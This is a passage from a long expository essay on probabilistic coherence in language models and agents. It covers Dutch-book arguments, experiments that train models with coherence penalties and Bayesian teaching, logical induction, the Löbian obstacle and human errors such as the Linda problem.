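| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each view is coherent. If the model answers each question in a separate session and always gives its most probable answer, its answers will be 30% for A and 40% for B, as in the first view. But its answer for "A or B" will be 30%, because the second and third views both give that figure and their combined probability is higher than the first's. If the model bets at these prices, it buys a $100 ticket on A for $30 and one on B for $40, sells a $100 ticket on "A or B" for $30, and loses $40 whatever happens.

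A model can also make circular choices, picking A over B, B over C, and C over A. This can happen when it divides its confidence among several rankings of the three options and picks the likelier winner of each pair. A board's majority votes can form a circle in the same way.

Goldstein concludes that the architecture of language models guarantees such failures. Goldstein assumes that a model's next-word probabilities respect the meanings of statements, and that the model stays uncertain about which number to report. The second assumption is doubtful. A person with these three views would average them and report 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which are coherent. A model could also work out the average for A first and then put nearly all its probability on "21%". Goldstein doubts that a model would become so certain, because its training rewards spreading probability over many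 possible continuations. But GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts, for example, hardly varied when Andrews and Sarkar repeated their questions.

A designer can also average outside the model, by reading the probabilities of all the possible answers instead of taking the top one. If Goldstein's first assumption holds, these averages are coherent. Goldstein also grants that nothing in principle prevents coherence within a single conversation, where the model can take its earlier answers into account. Goldstein therefore identifies a weakness in a common way of using language models, but doesn't show that training can't remove it.

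### Turning a Dutch book into a penalty

The two-author problem arises because the loss never compares answers, so the natural remedy is to add a comparison. Andrews proposed using the arbitrage profit for this, and Dragonevskiy tried it. A training step has four parts:

1. A program generates linked statements, such as "Everest is higher than K2" and "It is not the case that Everest is higher than K2".
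2. The model responds to each statement separately, and the program reads its credence from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word.
3. The program computes the largest sure profit. For credences p and q in a statement and its negation, this is |p + q − 1| / 2. For credences p and q in the same statement in two formats, it is |p − q| / 2.
4. The optimiser adjusts the model's weights to reduce the ordinary loss plus λ times the profit, where λ sets how much coherence counts.

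If the credences in a statement and its negation add up to more than 1, lowering either one reduces the penalty. This requires no information about whether the statement is true. For any incoherent pair, the accuracy theorem guarantees that some coherent pair has a lower squared error, so the penalty needn't harm accuracy. But the penalty is zero for every coherent pair, including 0.5 and 0.5, so it doesn't move the model towards a more accurate one.

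Andrews recommends giving the model a single role, such as weather forecaster, in each batch of questions, since it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. He also suggests wording the same problem in several ways, so that the penalty covers contradictions between paraphrases.

### Collapse into empty coherence

Before training anything, Dragonevskiy measured four open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Dragonevskiy had decided beforehand to abandon the project if every model's median profit was below 0.05. The highest median was 0.024, so that condition was met. Dragonevskiy accepted the result for the measure as defined, but found large failures on particular kinds of question that the median didn't reflect.

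On yes/no questions in Russian, the 1.5-billion-parameter model (1.5B) had a median profit of 0.472 on pairs of a statement and its negation, close to the maximum of 0.5. Its credence in the same statement also changed by about 30 percentage points on average (an average profit of 0.151) between a yes/no question in Russian and a true/false question in English. The 7B model's credence changed by about 13 points. This fits the two-author theorem, but a weaker understanding of Russian could also explain it.

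Dragonevskiy then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B in two experiments. In each, the control runs learned only from facts, while the other runs also had the penalty. The table gives the median profit on negation pairs, the average profit between formats, and the share of correct answers to new factual questions and to questions that require chaining comparisons.

| Training | Negation profit | Profit between formats | Facts correct | Chains correct |
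|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55.3% | 73.0% |
| First experiment: facts only | 0.331 | 0.094 | 86.2% | 95.0% |
| First experiment: facts and penalty | 0.003 | 0.043 | 78.9% | 70.4% |
| Second experiment: facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83.2% | 94.0% |
| Second experiment: facts, penalty and accuracy term | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 84.8% | 91.4% |

Before training, the sum of the model's credences in a statement and its negation typically differed from 1 by 0.47. Training on facts alone increased this difference, even though the model's factual answers improved greatly. With the penalty, the typical difference fell to less than 0.01.

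Runs in the first experiment varied widely around the averages. One of the four penalised runs was both coherent and accurate, with 85.5% of facts and 97.5% of chains correct. Two others did no better than chance on the chains. Dragonevskiy found two forms of collapse. In one, the model gave every statement a credence of 0.5, which is coherent but uninformative. In the other, it gave extreme credences that agreed with one another but no longer depended on whether the statements were true.

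The second experiment added an accuracy term, which penalised the squared error of the model's credences in statements whose truth value was available to the program. It left out statements about fictional things, for which 0.5 is the honest answer. Eight of the ten runs avoided collapse, and one of the other two missed the required chain score by one percentage point. The model scored slightly higher than the control on facts, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs, so the safest conclusion is that coherence training did not reduce factual accuracy.

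Dragonevskiy had also lowered λ from 1 to 0.3, but the weaker penalty doesn't explain the improvement, because four further runs that used the accuracy term with λ at 1 also did well. The improvement might have come partly from another change in the second experiment, where Dragonevskiy kept the best version of the model from each run, judged by both coherence and accuracy on separate test questions.

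### Larger models and the source of the gains

The same settings worked less well on a 7B model. The negation profit fell from 0.118 to zero, but the profit between formats fell by a factor of only 1.9, just short of the target of 2 that Dragonevskiy had set beforehand. The runs also missed the targets for factual accuracy and stability, and one of the four collapsed to 51.3% accuracy on facts. Four later runs, with either a weaker penalty or a stronger accuracy term, all avoided collapse. That suggests the method needs new settings for each model size, though four runs are too few to show how reliable the new settings are.

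To find out which part of the training produced the gains, Dragonevskiy ran the 1.5B experiment with the accuracy term but without the penalty. The profit between formats was 0.137, no better than the control's 0.116, so that improvement came from the penalty. On negation, the accuracy term alone cut the profit from 0.282 to 0.118, and the penalty produced the rest of the reduction. The accuracy term helps here because it pulls the credence in a true statement towards 1 and the credence in its negation towards 0.

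Dragonevskiy also compared training with adjusting the untrained model's answers to the nearest coherent values, which takes little compute. The adjustment raised the share of correct answers on negation pairs from 52.7% to 61.2%, but lowered it on paraphrase pairs from 50.0% to 46.8%. The fall is compatible with the accuracy theorem, which concerns squared error. Suppose a model gives a true statement a credence of 0.55 in one wording and 0.35 in another. Moving both to 0.45 lowers the total squared error from 0.625 to 0.605, but makes the one correct answer wrong.

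The penalised model got 84.8% of facts right, but it had also learned from facts, and the control got 83.2% without the penalty. These results therefore don't prove that training works better than correction. A fairer test would apply the correction to the control.

All these runs relied on a program that was given the relations between statements. Ordinary text doesn't supply this information, so Dragonevskiy replaced the exact calculation with a small network that had to find profitable bets among four genuine pairs and four decoys. Its only inputs were the prices and surface features such as negation words. The network learned to put 75% of its stakes on genuine pairs, up from about half, and the language model it trained became about as coherent as in the earlier runs. But accuracy on chains fell to 73.5%, so this kind of training may be less stable.

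### Coherent probabilities inside the model

A model whose answers are incoherent might still contain coherent probabilities. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, looked for them in the embedding, the list of numbers that represents a question inside the model. They trained a second network to compress each embedding into a code of ten numbers, so that flipping the sign of the first number would turn the code for a question into the code for its opposite. Reading that first number as log-odds gives a question and its opposite probabilities that sum to 1. The training used neither the true probabilities nor the model's stated ones.

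Zhu and colleagues tested this on questions about dice, using the model Gemma 2 9B. On new questions, the model's stated probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to a total that was off from 1 by 0.137 on average. For the probabilities recovered from its embeddings, the average error in the total was 0.038, but the probabilities themselves were no more accurate. Dividing each pair of stated probabilities by its sum reduced the error in the total to 0.002, with about the same accuracy. However, division needs the answers to both questions, while the embedding method can produce a probability from just one.

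Goldstein objects that internal probabilities don't count as beliefs unless they guide what the model does. This matters to engineers too, because recovering a coherent probability from the embedding doesn't change the model's answers or choices.

### Learning from a Bayesian's guesses

Developers can also train a model to imitate a system that is already coherent. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests this on a task in which an assistant recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds. After each round, the assistant learns which flight the user preferred and must infer how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. A Bayesian program can solve this task exactly by treating all 624 possible sets of preferences as equally likely at the start and updating their probabilities after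 each choice.

One group of models learned from the user's actual choices, and another from the Bayesian program's recommendations, which were often wrong in the early rounds. Training on the program's recommendations worked better. After five rounds, Gemma 2 9B recommended the right flight 76% of the time if it had learned from the program and 61% if it had learned from the correct answers, compared with 37% before training and 81% for the program itself. This is likely because the evidence in the first round isn't enough to determine the correct answer, so a model trained on that answer learns to make choices the evidence doesn't support, while the program's recommendations are based only on the evidence.

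With real people as users, the models that had learned to imitate the Bayesian program outperformed it, even though they imitated it imperfectly. The program's updating was perfectly coherent, but it relied on the assumption that people always choose according to their preferences, and the participants often didn't.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines what this training changes inside Gemma. The model that had learned from the Bayesian program agreed with that program's recommendations 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model that had learned from correct answers. Its activations also encoded the probabilities prescribed by Bayes' rule more accurately. When the researchers altered these internal beliefs, the model's recommendations changed, but only partly, and more accurate beliefs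 didn't predict better recommendations. The training therefore seems to give the model something like Bayesian beliefs that only partly control its choices.

### Stable beliefs and accurate forecasts

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model to be coherent without an outside teacher. They used the rule that a present credence should equal the expected future credence. They first had the model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one session, with its earlier answers in view. Its average credences drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The researchers then trained the model to make its early credences match its later ones.

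The training greatly reduced the drift, and the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B stayed about the same on three sets of questions. The effect on calibration varied. When the prompt included one of the model's own earlier answers, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.246 to 0.123 on one set but rose from 0.125 to 0.194 on another. With five earlier answers, the gap shrank on all three sets. Kim and colleagues point out that the method makes the model's beliefs stable whether or not they are true, because the model supplies its own training targets.

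Rewarding accurate forecasts can also make a model more coherent. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward forecasts that matched real outcomes. This reduced the model's violations on the consistency tests of Paleka and colleagues, although the training didn't target consistency. This makes sense because true probabilities are always coherent, so a forecaster that gets closer to them has less room for contradiction. But the method requires known outcomes, whereas a coherence penalty can use questions that nobody can answer yet.

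### What transfers, and what coherence needs from the truth

Training for coherence is most useful if it carries over to questions outside the training set. In Dragonevskiy's second experiment, the penalty covered only pairs of statements, but coherence also improved on sets of three, such as "A is higher than B", "B is higher than C" and "A is higher than C". The average profit on these was 0.0015, compared with 0.0036 before training and 0.020 for the control. In the first experiment, however, the profit on "and" statements was no lower than before training.

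Some of the learning depends on wording. Dragonevskiy repeated the method on a second model, Phi-3.5, and tested it with "it is false that", a phrase it had not been trained on. The negation profit was 0.005, far below the control's 0.126 but well above the almost perfect score on the familiar phrase. All these statements came from templates, so nobody knows how much of the gain would carry over to ordinary conversation.

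Bayesian teaching transferred to new tasks better than training on correct answers did. Qiu and colleagues took models trained on flight choices and tested them on hotels and on real products from a shopping site. On hotels, Gemma chose correctly 66% of the time after learning from the Bayesian program and 53% after learning from correct answers. On shopping, the figures were 73% and 61%. The shopping result matters more because the range of possible preferences there is too large and vague for anyone to write the Bayesian program.

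There is less evidence on preferences. Andrews mentions a study in which Aguiar and Kashaev trained a forecasting model on artificial purchases that obeyed the revealed-preference axiom, and the model then predicted real consumers' choices better. But the study tested predictions of other people's choices, so it doesn't show that a penalty would make an agent's own choices consistent.

A model whose coherence transfers perfectly may still have learned only to be confident. Dragonevskiy re-examined the untrained 7B model and found that its low profits had come with credences close to 0 or 1 on almost every kind of question.

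The accuracy term guards against this only on questions whose answers are known. For a forecast about 2035, a coherence penalty can make the model's probability consistent with its other forecasts, some of which may be about next month. Once the outcomes of those are known, they are a reason to revise the 2035 forecast too. If none of the linked questions can be settled sooner, the forecasts can be coherent but wrong for years before anyone finds out.

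## Can an agent with limited computing power be coherent?

A program can check whether an agent's forecasts for 2035 are consistent with each other before anyone knows the outcomes, provided the list is short and the links between the questions are simple. But no computer can fully satisfy the probability axioms, because they apply to every statement the agent can express and require certainty about every logical truth, including truths nobody has had time to work out. An agent can still meet weaker standards, and a designer can hard-code the relations between statements that the agent already knows.

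### Logical omniscience

A coherent agent gives credence 1 to every certain truth. That is easy for "the die will land on some number from one to six", but mathematical truths are certain too, however hard they are to discover. For example, nobody has calculated digit number 10^100 of π. With ten possibilities and no known reason to favour any of them, a credence of 0.1 that the digit is a 7 seems right, as does a credence of 0.5 that it is even. But the digit is already fixed, so the axioms require a credence of 1 in each claim if it is true and 0 if it is false.

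*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) derives the same demand, which philosophers call logical omniscience, from a rule that looks harmless. If A implies B, the credence in B must be at least as high as the credence in A. In classical logic, any statement implies every mathematical truth. So if the digit is 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is 7, and the agent must be at least as sure of this as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

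Thinking is enough to settle uncertainty about the digit, but only observation can settle uncertainty about the weather. Someone who can't predict what a computer will print may have either kind of uncertainty. They may know the input and the program but not have had time to work out the result, or they may not know the input because it depended on a coin toss they didn't see. Conditionalization, the rule for revising credences on new evidence, was made for uncertainty that observation settles. An agent that could change its credences only by conditionalizing on observations could never learn anything by calculation.

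Scientists often learn in this second way. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein showed that general relativity explains it. His calculation raised confidence in the theory without any new data. A logically omniscient agent would have become more confident in the theory as soon as the original data arrived.

The Dutch book argument has the same weakness. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit can guarantee a profit against an agent with credence 0.1, so the agent would count as irrational merely for having a slower computer. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that this makes the standard implausibly strong, because the bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the agent doesn't.

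In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a more realistic standard: an agent must respect a logical relation only once it knows the relation holds. The credence of 0.1 is then acceptable until someone calculates the digit. Garrabrant and colleagues object that such proposals don't determine what the credence should be before the calculation. An agent that gave the digit claim a credence of 0.97 for no reason would also meet Hacking's standard.

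Engineers already build systems that meet something like Hacking's standard. A Bayesian network or a constrained layer enforces only the relations its designer wrote down. If "the digit is a 7" is one of its variables, the network can assign it a probability of 0.1 without violating any of those relations.

### Why checking coherence is hard

Even a finite list of credences can be impractical to check for coherence. Andrews notes that the linear program for finding a Dutch book can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the time required grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. But that size includes the number of most specific outcomes, which can double with every statement added.

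There is probably no fast general way to check coherence, as a seating problem illustrates. Suppose a wedding has 100 guests, three tables and a list of pairs who mustn't share a table. The planner is certain that each listed pair will sit apart. Those beliefs are coherent only if some seating plan separates every pair. There are about 5 × 10^47 possible plans. Checking a proposed plan is easy, but no known method always finds a working plan quickly when one exists. Computer scientists call such problems NP-complete, and a fast method for one would yield a fast method for all of them.

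A set of credences is coherent if some probability distribution matches it. Deciding whether such a distribution exists is called probabilistic satisfiability, and Dragonevskiy notes that this problem has been known to be NP-complete since 1988. For 100 statements, if any distribution matches the credences, then so does one that gives positive probability to at most 101 outcomes. That distribution is quick to check but can be very hard to find.

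The usual compromise is to check only small groups of statements for coherence. A list of 100 statements contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and each group can be checked with a tiny linear program. Dragonevskiy shows that for any fixed group size, the total work grows only polynomially with the length of the list.

Small groups can hide a contradiction, however. Suppose the wedding has just two tables, and the planner has credence 0.9 in each of these statements:

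- Ann and Bob will sit apart.
- Bob and Cleo will sit apart.
- Ann and Cleo will sit apart.

Any two of these statements could be true together, so every pair passes. But with two tables, at least two of the three guests must share one, so $1 tickets on all three statements pay at most $2, and the planner would buy them for $2.70. Checking triples catches this, but it can miss incoherence in a longer ring of guests. With five guests in a ring and credence 0.9 that each sits apart from the next, every group of four statements passes. The full set of five is incoherent, since the tickets cost $4.50 and pay at most $4.

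Partial checks are still worth running. Dragonevskiy proves that moving the credences to the nearest set that passes the chosen checks lowers the total squared error in every possible outcome. A developer with only enough computing power to repair pairs of credences therefore reduces this error, even if contradictions remain among larger groups.

### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a standard for an agent's credences before it has a proof. The standard treats those credences as prices in a market. In *Stuff That's Happened*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the idea as a marketplace for "mathematical truth futures".

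Each day, a theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements, and the agent publishes its credences. As in a Dutch book, the agent must buy or sell $1 tickets at the matching prices. It trades with programs called traders, which place orders based on that day's prices and all earlier ones. An efficient trader must work out its strategy for day n in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also vary with the prices without sudden jumps.

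Most statements have no proof yet, so nobody knows what a trader's tickets are worth. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value them under every assignment of "true" and "false" compatible with what has been proved so far. A trader exploits the agent if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. An agent is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

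Suppose an agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and the proof appears on day 10. A trader that buys one ticket a day risks less than $5 before the proof. After that, each ticket earns a guaranteed 50 cents. The trader is $500 ahead by day 1,000 and still gaining, so the agent isn't a logical inductor.

A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever settle. Suppose the prover shows that at least one of two statements is true, but neither can be proved on its own. If their tickets cost 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy ten of each for $5 and hold a portfolio worth at least $10.

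The standard is weaker than a ban on Dutch books because it tolerates limited losses. An agent with credence 0.1 in a claim about a digit of π may lose 90 cents on a $1 bet with a trader that has calculated the digit. But the agent can't keep losing forever to the same efficient strategy.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an ordinary computer program can meet this standard. Their algorithm sets each day's prices in four steps:

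1. It takes the first n traders, on day n, from a list that contains every efficient trader.
2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down each copy's orders so that it can't lose more than its budget.
3. It merges the copies into one large trader. The copy of trader k with budget b gets weight 2^(−k−b), so later traders and larger budgets count for less.
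4. It searches for prices at which this merged trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars that day, whatever turns out to be true.

The last step works because prices can adjust to the orders. If the merged trader buys a ticket below 60 cents and sells it above 60, the algorithm can set the price at 60, and no trade occurs. If the trader would buy at any price, the algorithm can charge $1, and a ticket bought at that price can't make a profit. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist for all the statements at once. The algorithm finds a close approximation to these prices by trying one set of fractions after another.

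The merged trader's gains always stay below $1 because they can't exceed 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the merged trader would too, because it contains a fixed share of that trader's orders and the other copies can lose at most $2 in total. So no efficient trader can exploit the market.

### What the prices learn

Garrabrant and colleagues prove most of their theorems by describing a trader that would get rich if the theorem were false. For example, if the price of a statement kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60 forever, so every price must settle. The settled prices obey the probability axioms, because a trader could exploit any lasting violation as a bettor exploits an incoherent agent.

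Earlier algorithms were also coherent in the limit. The more useful theorems concern what the market learns before the proofs arrive. One example involves a program that always prints 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this in general, and that takes longer and longer to run. The nth statement is that the program will print 0, 1 or 2 on the nth input. From some day onwards, a logical inductor prices the nth statement close to $1 by day n, even if running the program on that input would take centuries. It also learns to make the separate prices for "prints 0", "prints 1" and "prints 2" add up to about $1 while it still can't tell which is right. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the way the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after verifying enough of them.

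If no efficient method can predict very late digits of π, the inductor learns to price "this digit is a 7" at about 10 cents until it can calculate the digit. This fills the gap in Hacking's proposal, because a trader would exploit an agent that kept answering 0.97 over a long series of such claims.

### No guarantee on any particular day

These theorems allow a logical inductor to have bad credences on any finite number of days. If someone replaced all of its credences with 0 on day 23, it would still be a logical inductor, because exploiting one day's mistakes yields only a limited profit. Garrabrant and colleagues also describe an inductor that, on day 17, hasn't yet learned how "and" works for some pair of statements. It might give "A and B" a credence of 0.12 and B alone 0.01. The ratio rule would then put the probability of A given B at 1,200%.

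Nobody can calculate how long to wait for good answers either. Suppose a program could compute, for any statement and any price below $1, a deadline by which the statement's price must have passed that level if the statement is provable. An unprovable statement's price settles below $1, so it would eventually miss one of these deadlines. The program could then determine whether any statement is provable, which is known to be impossible for theories that can describe ordinary computation.

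The algorithm is also far too slow to run. It searches by brute force through traders and prices, and a user can't direct it towards a question that matters. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". A version with simpler traders would run faster but learn fewer patterns, and Garrabrant and colleagues leave open whether it could work well in a limited field. Dragonevskiy used a small trader network based on the same idea in training, but that network lacks the algorithm's guarantee.

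A constrained output layer makes an agent's probabilities exactly coherent immediately, but only for a short list of statements, whereas logical induction covers every statement in its language without guaranteeing coherence by any particular time.

### Credences about credences

More computing power wouldn't remove every obstacle. An agent that can reason about arithmetic and about its own credences can express the sentence "My credence in this sentence is below one half." Suppose the agent knows its own credences exactly. If its credence in the sentence is below one half, it knows the sentence is true and should give it 1. If its credence is one half or more, it knows the sentence is false and should give it 0. No credence is stable, so such an agent can't be coherent.

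In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two colleagues proved that an agent can avoid the contradiction and have coherent credences if its knowledge of them is almost exact rather than exact. Whenever its credence in a statement lies strictly between two fractions, the agent is certain that it does. Credences of 0.4 and 0.6 in the troublesome sentence still fail, because the agent would be certain which side of one half its credence was on. But 0.5 works, because the agent is certain that its credence lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and between any closer pair of fractions around one half, yet is unsure whether it is just below one half. The proof shows that such credences exist but doesn't give a program for computing them.

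Logical induction does supply an answer, but only in the long run. Consider a series of sentences, one for each day, in which the nth is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents on day n. A trader that bought whenever the price was below 50 cents and otherwise sold would leave the market with no stable price. The ban on sudden jumps excludes that trader. A permitted trader must reduce its orders gradually as the price approaches 50 cents, so there is a price at which it stops trading. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the credences in these sentences converge to one half.

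A forecasting system may well have to predict something that depends on its own forecast, such as whether it will advise customers to sell. A rule requiring the system to be exactly certain about its own outputs could be impossible to satisfy. Allowing a small margin of error would avoid this paradox.

### The Löbian obstacle

A related difficulty affects agents that act only on proofs. For example, a robot might be allowed to replace its software only after proving that every action of the new version will be safe. The new version will also act only on proofs, using the same rules of proof. The robot can't examine every future action in advance, so it needs a general principle that if these rules prove an action is safe, then it is safe.

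The robot can't prove this principle. Suppose its rules could prove, for every statement, that if they prove the statement, it is true. Then they could prove that if "0 = 1" is provable, 0 equals 1. Since they also prove that 0 isn't 1, they would prove that "0 = 1" is unprovable, and hence that they are free of contradiction. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent system containing enough arithmetic can prove this about itself. In 1955, Martin Löb proved the stronger result that such a system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. To trust the new version's proof that some action is safe, the robot would therefore need its own proof that the action is safe.

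Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013. The robot could approve a successor with weaker rules of proof, but that successor could approve only a still weaker one, so each generation would be able to prove less.

Probabilities allow a weaker kind of self-trust. Once a logical inductor has learned how its credences behave, its credence in a statement, conditional on its own later credence being above 95%, is roughly 95% or more. It also learns to assign high probability to its theory having no contradiction with a proof shorter than any given computable limit, even if that limit grows very quickly from day to day. Its credence that the theory contains no contradiction at all stays below 1, which puts it in a similar position to most people who rely on mathematics.

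This doesn't fully solve the robot's problem. The theorem concerns beliefs, and logical induction has no rule for deciding when a belief is strong enough to justify the robot replacing its own software. But the obstacle arises from requiring the agent to prove its own reliability, and a designer can hard-code the probability axioms without requiring that.

### Choosing without omniscience

In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended the approach from beliefs to choices with a theory of bounded inductive rationality. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions, and for each one it picks an option and estimates the reward. Simple programs, called hypotheses, compete to guide the choice. Each recommends an option and promises a certain reward.

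The theory has two requirements. In the long run, the agent must not overestimate its rewards on average. And if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it, and may reject it only if those rewards don't arrive. An agent that meets both requirements learns to value a ticket that pays $1 if an unpredictable digit of π has a particular value at about 10 cents, as expected-utility theory recommends for the same bet on a fair ten-sided die. The theory also covers games in which other players predict the agent's behavior, where assuming logical omniscience can produce contradictions.

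The theory doesn't impose any of the expected-utility axioms. Something like expected-utility behaviour develops because agents that ignore better advice miss out on rewards. But the agent has to test tempting hypotheses infinitely often, so the theory suits repeated, low-stakes decisions much better than irreversible ones. Like logical induction, it doesn't rule out a foolish choice on any given day.

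### What slight incoherence costs

The philosopher Julia Staffel, partly in work with Glauber De Bona, argues that an agent that can't be perfectly coherent still benefits from getting closer to coherence, if it moves in the right direction. For example, the earlier forecaster has credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, and the nearest coherent pair is 0.6 and 0.4. Moving halfway there, to 0.65 and 0.45, cuts the sure loss on two $1 tickets from 20 cents to 10. It also lowers the total squared error by 0.015 whether or not it rains, which is three quarters of the improvement from moving all the way.

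The direction of the change matters, though. Credences of 0.95 and 0.1 add up to 1.05, so they are even closer to coherence than the halfway pair. But if the day stays dry, their total squared error is 1.71, compared with 0.74 for the original pair. A system that rewarded any reduction in incoherence might therefore make its forecasts much worse.

Small errors could also build up over a long argument. Dragonevskiy limits how much they can do so by extending a 1975 theorem by the philosopher Ernest Adams. Suppose an agent starts from a claim with credence 0.98 and reasons in five steps. Each step adds a premise with credence of at least 0.99, and the agent's credence in each step's conclusion falls short of what coherence requires by at most 0.005. The agent's doubt about the final conclusion (1 minus its credence) is then at most 0.02 + 5 × (0.01 + 0.005) = 0.095, so its credence is at least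 0.905. Perfect coherence would raise that minimum only to 0.93. After fifty steps the minimum falls to 0.23, but even for a perfectly coherent agent it would be only 0.48. In this example, uncertain premises lower the minimum more than slight incoherence does.

### What a designer can still hard-code

These results rule out one version of hard-coding, which requires an agent to satisfy every axiom for every statement at every moment. Engineers can still build the version they actually use, in which the system obeys a finite list of known relations. Computing power limits how long and interconnected that list can be, but a system can still make its credences in rain and no rain sum to 1.

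The list should contain only established relations. A system that must assign 0 or 1 to unproved mathematical claims will have to guess, and a wrong guess could be hard to undo because Bayes' rule can never raise a credence from 0. It is safer to give such claims credences strictly between 0 and 1 until there is a proof.

The system must also be able to add to the list. Suppose a planning agent gives credence 0.6 to finishing a warehouse by May and 0.7 to finishing a road by May. It then works out that both jobs need the same crane for the whole of April, so at most one can be finished in time. The two credences must now add up to at most 1, so the agent has to lower at least one of them, although nothing in the outside world has changed. An agent that could revise its credences only in response to outside events would be unable to correct the incoherence it had just discovered.

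Someone who saw the clash before the agent did could have sold it both tickets at a guaranteed profit. No design can rule out every such loss, because the agent will always have consequences it hasn't yet worked out. But a designer can make the agent recalculate its credences as soon as it discovers a new relation, so that nobody can exploit the same oversight twice.

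## Where do the axioms conflict with how people reason and with reasonable judgement?

Recalculating credences after discovering an incoherence improves them only if the axioms are right about that case. People break all of the axioms, and often they are mistaken. When researchers showed a group of doctors that they had rated two symptoms together as more probable than one of them alone, the doctors didn't defend their answers. But many people who break the independence axiom understand the conflict and stand by their choices, and some philosophers and economists think they are right to. So designers can rule out the doctors' mistake without controversy, but to enforce independence they must take a side in an open dispute.

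### The Linda problem

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports the best-known mistake. In the study, 142 students read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and as a student cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They were asked which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second option.

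Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so judging Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller violates the probability axioms. Someone with credence 0.1 in "bank teller" and 0.3 in "feminist bank teller" will sell a $1 ticket on "bank teller" for 10 cents and buy a $1 ticket on "feminist bank teller" for 30 cents. They lose at least 20 cents whatever turns out to be true of Linda.

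Tversky and Kahneman tried hard to eliminate the error. When they changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When they offered $10 for a winning bet, 56% bet on the feminist bank teller. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error. Practising doctors made it even in their own field. When they ranked the likely symptoms of a patient with a blood clot in the lung, most put shortness of breath together with partial paralysis above partial paralysis alone. Across five medical problems, their error rate averaged 91%.

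Tversky and Kahneman argue that people answer by judging how well a description fits a stereotype, and that adding "feminist" improves the fit. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, reply that many of these people made no mistake, because they took "probable" to mean something like "plausible". The experimenter has just described Linda, so a listener who assumes the description is relevant will look for an interpretation of the question that uses it.

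To test how people understand the word "probability" in the Linda problem, Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 18 students in Munich to explain it to someone with limited German. Only 7 of the 39 paraphrases were mathematical. Another group first rated how typical a bank teller Linda was, which gave her description a use, and the share who judged "feminist bank teller" more probable than "bank teller" fell from 88% to 59%. When the researchers asked 20 students how many of 200 women fitting Linda's description were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, nobody gave a higher number for feminist bank tellers.

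Asking for frequencies doesn't always help, though. Kahneman and Tversky (1996) argued in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, a response to Gigerenzer's criticisms, that judgements of frequency are also open to large and systematic biases. In their 1983 study, one group of students estimated that four pages of a novel would contain about 13 seven-letter words ending in "ing". Another group estimated fewer than five seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has an "n" there.

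The conversational reading probably explains part of the Linda result, but not the bets people chose, since a ticket on "bank teller" wins whenever a ticket on "feminist bank teller" does, whatever "probable" means. The dispute still matters to anyone who enforces the rule on statements in ordinary language. If a system writes that a story is "more likely" with an extra detail, the phrase may mean that the story makes better sense with it. A checker that treats the phrase as a probability would then correct a statement that wasn't wrong.

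### How sampling produces incoherence

*The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) explains such errors as a side effect of a sensible method. On their account, the brain recalls or imagines a few cases and counts them instead of calculating probabilities. Suppose someone at a village fair can recall only one throw at a coconut, which hit the coconut and knocked it off its stick. Counting alone gives "hit" and "hit and knocked off" a probability of 1, and "hit but not knocked off" a probability of 0. These answers are coherent but far too confident to base on one throw.

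Zhu and colleagues propose that people correct for the small sample by adding imaginary cases, for instance one "yes" and one "no" for each question. The three answers then become 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. These are more sensible but no longer coherent, because the probabilities of the two ways of hitting the coconut add up to 1, while the probability of hitting it is only 2/3. The correction causes this incoherence, since all three answers use the same remembered throw. Drawing a new sample for each question adds more incoherence.

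If P is the probability a very large sample would give, N the number of cases and β the number of imaginary cases on each side, the average judgement is

(N × P + β) / (N + 2β).

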